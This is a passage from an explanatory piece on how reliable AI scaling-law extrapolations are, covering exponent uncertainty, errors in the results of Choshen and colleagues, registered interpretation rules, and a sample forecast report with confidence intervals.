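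Some forecasts go far beyond the scale at which they were tested. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) studied a method that enlarges a model during training. It correctly predicted the result of a run with eight times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. It then used its fitted scaling law to estimate how much compute the method would save over ordinary training at 10^25 FLOP, about 8,000 times the compute of that test run. The estimated saving grows from 1.6-fold at 10^20 FLOP to 2.7-fold at 10^25 FLOP. An error of 0.02 in the exponent behind that growth would change the estimated saving by 5% at the scale of the test run and by 26% at 10^25 FLOP.

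A successful prediction doesn't by itself confirm the exponent. In the invented example, a run with ten times the largest compute should have 74% of today's error rate if there is no floor, and 77% if there is a floor of 20%. Even at Delphi's distance, the two predictions are 47% and 54%, a difference about as large as the scatter.

Delphi tested one recipe on its own larger models, but most AI forecasts are about future models with different data and methods. Choshen and colleagues show how much worse that can be. They collected data on 485 models and estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws. In one test, they took the constants for model size, including the exponent, from earlier work and fitted only the rest. For OLMo, this predicted a 7-billion-parameter model from 1-billion-parameter checkpoints to within 1%. For OPT, a family of models from Meta, these were the errors in predicting the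 175-billion-parameter model:

| Largest model in the fit (parameters) | Extrapolation in model size | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 5.8-fold | 15% |
| 13 billion | 13-fold | 25% |
| 8.7 billion | 20-fold | 37% |

Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18% across all families. The assumed exponent gave a larger error than this in two of the three cases.

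Choshen and colleagues consider a 4% error in predicted loss the best one can typically expect, partly because training the same model from a different random start can change the loss by up to about that much. This error is small enough for choosing between many model designs, but it is large for forecasting compute. At Chinchilla's loss and published exponent, a 4% error in loss corresponds to a factor of 6 in compute in one direction and 11 in the other.

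### Rules set in advance

Registering a forecast before the result is known prevents the forecaster from picking the curve that happened to work. Registering a rule for interpreting the result also helps, particularly if the rule allows the verdict "undetermined". Canale's registered rule guarded against the temptation to report that the sycophancy exponent of 0.89 is below 1 and that scaling helps.

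The rule's margin of 0.1 also shows when more data are unlikely to help. An exponent counts as below the threshold only if its whole interval lies below 0.90. With an estimate of 0.89, the interval would have to be almost 40 times narrower, which would take roughly 1,400 times as many runs.

For the invented forecast, the rule could be to answer yes if the whole 95% interval for the exponent is above the break-even value, no if the whole interval is below it, and undetermined otherwise. Under this rule the answer is undetermined, although the probability of meeting the target is about 76%. Readers should get both the answer and the probability, because a company might reasonably act on that chance.

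### A sample statement

A proper report of the invented forecast could look like this:

> If the error rate has no floor, it will probably fall to a quarter of today's level within eight years (76%), but under our registered rule the answer is undetermined. We fitted an exponent of 0.13 by least squares on logarithmic axes, using five runs, one at each of five scales spanning a factor of 10,000 in compute. The runs scatter around the fitted line by about 16%. The 95% interval for the exponent is 0.066 to 0.194, using a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and reaching the target in eight years requires an exponent of about 0.108. We assumed that compute grows fivefold a year, so the forecast extends to 390,000 times the compute of our largest run. The median time to reach the target is 6.6 years, with an 80% range of 4.7 to 9.9 years and a 95% range of 3.4 to 16 years, including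 the correlated errors in the line's height and slope. If compute grows fourfold a year, the chance of meeting the target is 56%. Our data cannot rule out a floor. The central forecast is 8.1 years with a floor at 10% of today's error rate and 11.7 years with one at 20%, and with a floor at 25% or more the error rate never reaches the target. We have not tested the fit on a larger run. The data, code and covariance matrix are public.
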